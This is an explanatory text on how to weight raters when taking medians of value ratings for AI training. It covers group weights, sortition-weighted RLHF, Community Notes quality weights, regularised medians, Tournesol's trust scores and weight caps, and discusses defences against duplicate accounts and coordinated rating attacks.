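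Suppose the organisers want every individual to have the same influence, though the groups differ in size. A person determines the result only if their rating is their group's median and that median is the overall result. In a group of *n* exchangeable members, each has a 1/*n* chance of supplying the group's median, so individuals have equal influence only if each group's pivot share is proportional to its size.

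With many groups, a group's pivot share is roughly proportional to its weight times the density of its median at *M*, the centre of the distribution. Kurz and colleagues use this approximation to derive the weights for two cases.

If all ratings are independent and come from the same distribution, the median of *n* ratings has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√*n*, so its density at *M* is proportional to √*n*. A weight proportional to √*n* then makes the pivot share proportional to √*n* × √*n* = *n*, as required. For groups of 100 and 900, the weights should be in the ratio 1:3.

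In the other case, members of a group share an opinion that varies from item to item and differs from other groups' opinions. The group's median is this shared part plus the median of the individual parts. If the shared part dominates, the medians of large and small groups are about equally spread out and have the same density at *M*. The weights must then be proportional to *n*, a ratio of 1:9.

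Even a weak shared opinion brings the ratio close to 1:9 because individual differences mostly cancel out in a large group. With normally distributed ratings and a correlation of *r* between members of the same group, the variance of the group's median is approximately *r* + (1 − *r*)π/(2*n*) times the variance of one rating. This gives the following weights for a group of 900, if a group of 100 has a weight of 1:

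| Correlation within groups | Weight of the group of 900 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.001 | 3.6 |
| 0.01 | 6.1 |
| 0.05 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 |
| 0.3 | 8.9 |

An opinion that all the groups share moves every group's median by the same amount, so the relevant correlation excludes it and is smaller than the raw agreement among a group's members. But that correlation would still have to be tiny for the square-root rule to be right for groups of this size. Kurz and colleagues add that if people in different groups were interchangeable, nobody could object to redrawing the groups to have equal sizes, and unequal weights would be unnecessary.

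The square-root rule is better known from yes/no votes. *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit* (2021) traces it to Lionel Penrose, who studied assemblies in which each delegate casts the vote of a local majority. If voters decide by independent coin tosses, one person decides the vote of a group of *n* with probability about √(2/(π*n*)), which is 0.080 for a group of 100 and 0.027 for a group of 900. To offset this decline, delegates need voting power proportional to √*n*. With ratings, the chance of being the group's median falls faster, as 1/*n*, and the square root comes from the density of the medians. The two models lead to the same rule for different reasons, so evidence for one doesn't automatically support the other.

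### Why neither rule is reliable with few groups

If there are only two groups, of 100 and 900, the larger one decides every item under both rules, and members of the smaller one have no influence.

Five groups can still give odd results. Suppose the groups have 900, 400, 400, 100 and 100 members, and shared opinions dominate, so proportional weights should be right. The group medians are then effectively exchangeable, and each group's pivot share is its Shapley-Shubik index.

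| Group size | Proportional weight | Pivot share | Pivot share per 100 members | Square-root weight | Pivot share | Pivot share per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 9 | 0.600 | 0.067 | 3 | 0.400 | 0.044 |
| 400 (each) | 4 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 2 | 0.233 | 0.058 |
| 100 (each) | 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

Under proportional weights, the largest group can form a majority with any one of the other four, and only all four together can outvote it. The groups of 400 therefore gain nothing from their extra weight, and a member of a group of 100 has four times as much influence as a member of a group of 400. Square-root weights come much closer to giving members equal influence here, even though they were derived by assuming no shared opinions.

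The same square-root weights leave members of the small groups with about a third less influence than everyone else in the case they were derived for. If ratings are independent and normally distributed, numerical integration gives pivot shares of about 0.51 for the largest group (target 0.47), 0.21 for each group of 400 (target 0.21) and 0.04 for each group of 100 (target 0.05).

When group members share opinions, Kurz and colleagues therefore recommend choosing weights that make each group's Shapley-Shubik index, instead of its weight, proportional to the group's size. This is the inverse problem again, with groups in place of raters. Of the seven rules in the example, the one with weights 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comes closest to this proportionality.

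### Weights that make the raters representative

Existing systems that weight raters use methods for choosing weights that could also be used with a weighted median, although the systems themselves don't take a weighted median of value ratings. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) borrowed a method from citizens' assemblies. They used PRISM, a public dataset in which people from several countries compare AI answers, and set quotas for seven attributes, including age, religion and education, to match US adults. An algorithm then built a lottery over all panels of 145 people that met the quotas within 10%. It made the lowest chance of any person being selected as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

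The researchers' training framework, DemPO, used this lottery in two ways. The "hard panel" was a single draw of 145 people, and a model learned only from them. The "soft panel" kept all 1,394 raters and weighted each by their chance of being drawn. DemPO averaged each person's comparisons before weighting, so answering more questions didn't increase a person's influence.

Sana and colleagues evaluated the trained models on 3,000 questions they generated from 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write. GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers five times per question. The model trained on the hard panel came first, followed by those trained on a ready-made US subset of PRISM, the soft panel and the full pool without weights. The soft panel's model beat the full pool's in 52.0% of comparisons (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%), and the hard panel's beat it in 61.8%.

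These results are weak evidence for demographic weights. The soft panel is the more direct test of reweighting, and its advantage was small. It also averaged each person's comparisons, which the full pool did not, so the weights may not explain all of the gain. The hard panel's larger advantage comes from a single draw. Its training data contained a tenth as many comparisons, and the model was trained on each one about ten times as often. Sana and colleagues checked that larger changes to the model didn't explain the ranking, but another draw might have given a different result. Only 56 of the 145 panel members took part from the United States, although the quotas were American.

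The soft panel gives the average training objective of all the hard panels that the lottery might draw, because the objective is an average over raters. A weighted median lacks this property, so the median of the whole pool can differ from the average of the panels' medians. Organisers could still use selection probabilities as weights to make the pool resemble the population, but they couldn't claim that a typical panel would have chosen the same result.

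### Weights based on past ratings

In Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. The programme uses a model that separates a note's quality from its appeal to one political side. Once the model has accounted for ideology, it counts every rater equally. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes giving each rater a weight that depends on how closely their ratings track the estimated quality of notes.

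The method explains a rating as

general level + rater's leniency + ρᵢ × note quality + rater's ideology × note's ideology + noise.

The current system sets ρᵢ to 1 for everyone. The proposed method estimates ρᵢ along with everything else, then uses it as the rater's weight when averaging the ratings, after removing leniency and ideology from them. New raters start with a weight near 1. The resulting weights don't differ very much. The rater at the 1st percentile has 0.48 times the standard influence, the median rater 1.01 times, and the rater at the 99th percentile 1.45 times.

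Goyal and colleagues tested the method on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. They split each rater's history into random halves and used each half to estimate how closely the rater tracked quality. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.41 overall and 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, so the weights measure something stable, but only for active raters. The method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the current model to reach the same accuracy. Accuracy here means agreement with the same model's later estimate, so a consistently wrong model could also do well.

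They avoided that problem in simulations where the true quality was known. With 30% bad raters, the new method's error was 0.143, and the current model's was 0.194. In simulated attacks, groups of raters gave the lowest rating to popular notes from the other political side. The attacked notes moved 8% to 39% less than under the current model, so the weights reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

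Giving more weight to raters whose ratings the model can predict would be simpler, but Goyal and colleagues found that it favours the wrong people, because committed partisans are very predictable.

Goyal and colleagues answer the objection that weights like these reward conformity by arguing that the ideology term absorbs political disagreement, so such disagreement doesn't reduce anyone's weight. They found that weights were almost unrelated to how partisan a rater was (a correlation of −0.075). A domain expert who spots a flaw that most raters miss will gain weight if other people's later ratings confirm it.

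The reply is reasonable for notes about facts, but much less convincing for ratings of an AI system's values. People may never accept a minority's view of candour, and there may be no fact that would persuade them. Religious or cultural disagreement could also look like poor quality if the ideology term captures only politics. Goyal and colleagues describe their problem as gathering information instead of voting, which in Coyne's terms means the raters supply evidence. If the raters have authority instead, a weight based on agreement reduces their influence for dissenting.

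Under a median, such weights would also add to the influence that a group already gains from agreeing closely. In the earlier example of two equally weighted groups centred on 6, the more united group is pivotal two-thirds of the time. If the organisers take its closeness to 6 as a sign of accuracy and double its weight, it becomes pivotal four-fifths of the time. Raters could also gain weight by lying. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that someone could instead rate honestly for a long time to build up weight and then use it on a few targets.

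### A median that limits each rater's effect

A weighted median offers little protection on items that few people rate. If the only rater of an item has a weight of 1 and says 10, the median is 10. The modified median of Allouah and colleagues, the quadratically regularised median, adds a penalty for moving away from zero. With unequal weights and a default of *c* instead of zero, it is the value of *z* that minimises

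(*z* − *c*)²/(2*L*) + Σ*w*ᵢ|*z* − *x*ᵢ|.

Suppose the default is 5, *L* is 0.5 and the lone rater gives a score of 10. Moving the result *z* a small step from 5 towards 10 reduces its distance from the rater's score by the size of the step, but increases the penalty by (*z* − 5)/0.5 times that size. These changes are equal when *z* is 5.5, so that is the result. Three such raters would bring it to 6.5, and ten would bring it to 10.

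Leaving out a rater of weight *w* changes the result by at most *wL*. Changing a rating is like leaving the rater out and adding them back with a new rating, so the rater's reach is at most 2*wL*. The lone rater could have obtained any result from 4.5 to 5.5, a reach of exactly 1.

A small *L* also makes the panel slow to respond when its raters agree. If the organisers want to limit each rater of weight 1 to a reach of half a point, *L* must be 0.25. It then takes 20 such raters, all giving a score of 10, to move an item from 5 to 10. Halving the permitted reach doubles the number of raters required.

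The default affects the result more when raters disagree. On candour, the five-rater panel has a plain median of 6. With a default of 5, the regularised median is also 6 if *L* is 0.5, but it drops to 5.6 if *L* is 0.2. With a default of 0 and *L* at 0.5, it drops to 3. The choice of default can therefore matter more than any rater, so an influence audit should include whoever sets it.

The default has less influence on the result as the panel grows. With a default of 5 and *L* at 0.5, a result of 8 requires about six more raters above 8 than below it. A margin of six is large for a panel of 20 but trivial for a panel of 1,000. As *L* increases, the rule approaches the ordinary median.

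Raters still have no reason to exaggerate, because the rule is equivalent to an ordinary median that includes some fixed ratings. On a scale from 0 to 10 with a default of 5, these fixed ratings are spread evenly over the scale and have a total weight of 5/*L*. When *L* is 0.5, they have 10 units of weight. The lone rater brings the total to 11, and the running total reaches half of that at a rating of 5.5.

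### Duplicate accounts

If anyone can join the panel, one person can open many accounts and get a weight for each. Two-stage medians limit the damage, but only if each group's weight comes from population figures instead of the number of accounts. A thousand fake nurses then can't increase the total weight of nurses, though they can still take over the nurses' median.

*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general defence. The system has run since September 2023 on Tournesol, a website where more than 10,000 active users have compared over 35,000 YouTube videos to say which they would recommend more widely. Solidago gives each user a trust score between 0 and 1. Users who confirm an email address from an organisation that controls its accounts, such as the World Health Organization, start with full trust and can then vouch for others.

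A user with a trust of 1 who vouches for *k* people adds 0.8/(5 + *k*) to the trust of each. A single vouch adds 0.13, while ten add 0.05 each, or 0.53 in total. The total from direct vouches can never exceed 0.8. The recipients can vouch for further accounts, but each step passes on less trust. Hoang and colleagues prove that the changes a user's vouches make to everyone's trust add up to at most four times that user's own trust, however many fake accounts there are.

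Users without trust still get a small vote because the system adds some weight beyond people's trust scores. On each video, this extra weight can total at most 2 units plus 10% of the raters' combined trust. Suppose 30 fully trusted users and 1,000 untrusted accounts rate a video publicly. The limit is 5 units, so each untrusted account gets a weight of 0.005. Together, the untrusted accounts have 5 of the 35 units, or 14%, compared with 97% if there were no limit.

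If no trusted user has rated the video, the 1,000 accounts hold all the weight, even though it totals only 2 units. A plain median would let them choose the score. Tournesol uses a weighted version of the regularised rule with *L* at 0.1, so they can move the score by at most 0.2 from its default of zero, or about 20 points on the displayed scale of −100 to 100.

Tournesol uses the 0.2 quantile instead of the median, so a video gets a high score only if about four-fifths of the weight supports it. (The printed formula has its two slopes swapped and would give the 0.8 quantile.) In simulations, a larger *L* made the scores more accurate when most users were trustworthy, but a smaller *L* gave better protection when many weren't. Hoang and colleagues report no measurements of real attacks on the site, and their evidence that users liked the change is informal.

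### Capping a rater's weight

A cap is a simpler limit that reduces any weight share above a chosen maximum. The organisers then recompute the shares, because lowering one raises the others. On a panel of *n*, the cap can't be lower than 1/*n*, and a cap of exactly 1/*n* makes all the weights equal.

The organisers can choose the largest reach they will allow a rater and set the cap on weight to match. If no rater has more than 10% of the total weight, none can move the result outside the range between the 0.444 and 0.556 quantiles of the other ratings. The cap limits reach in quantiles, not in points, so if the other raters split into two camps, a rater with a small share of the weight can still move the result from one camp to the other. Only a rule like the regularised median prevents this.

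On a small panel, a cap can have no effect or a very large one. On the five-rater panel, where A has a third of the weight, a cap of 26% reduces A's weight from 3 to about 2.1. The same groups still have a majority, including A and B together, so the median stays the same on every possible item and A's index stays at 0.400. A cap of 24% also reduces the weights of B and C, and the five weights become about 1.7, 1.7, 1.7, 1 and 1. Any three raters then have a majority and no pair does, so everyone's index becomes 0.200.
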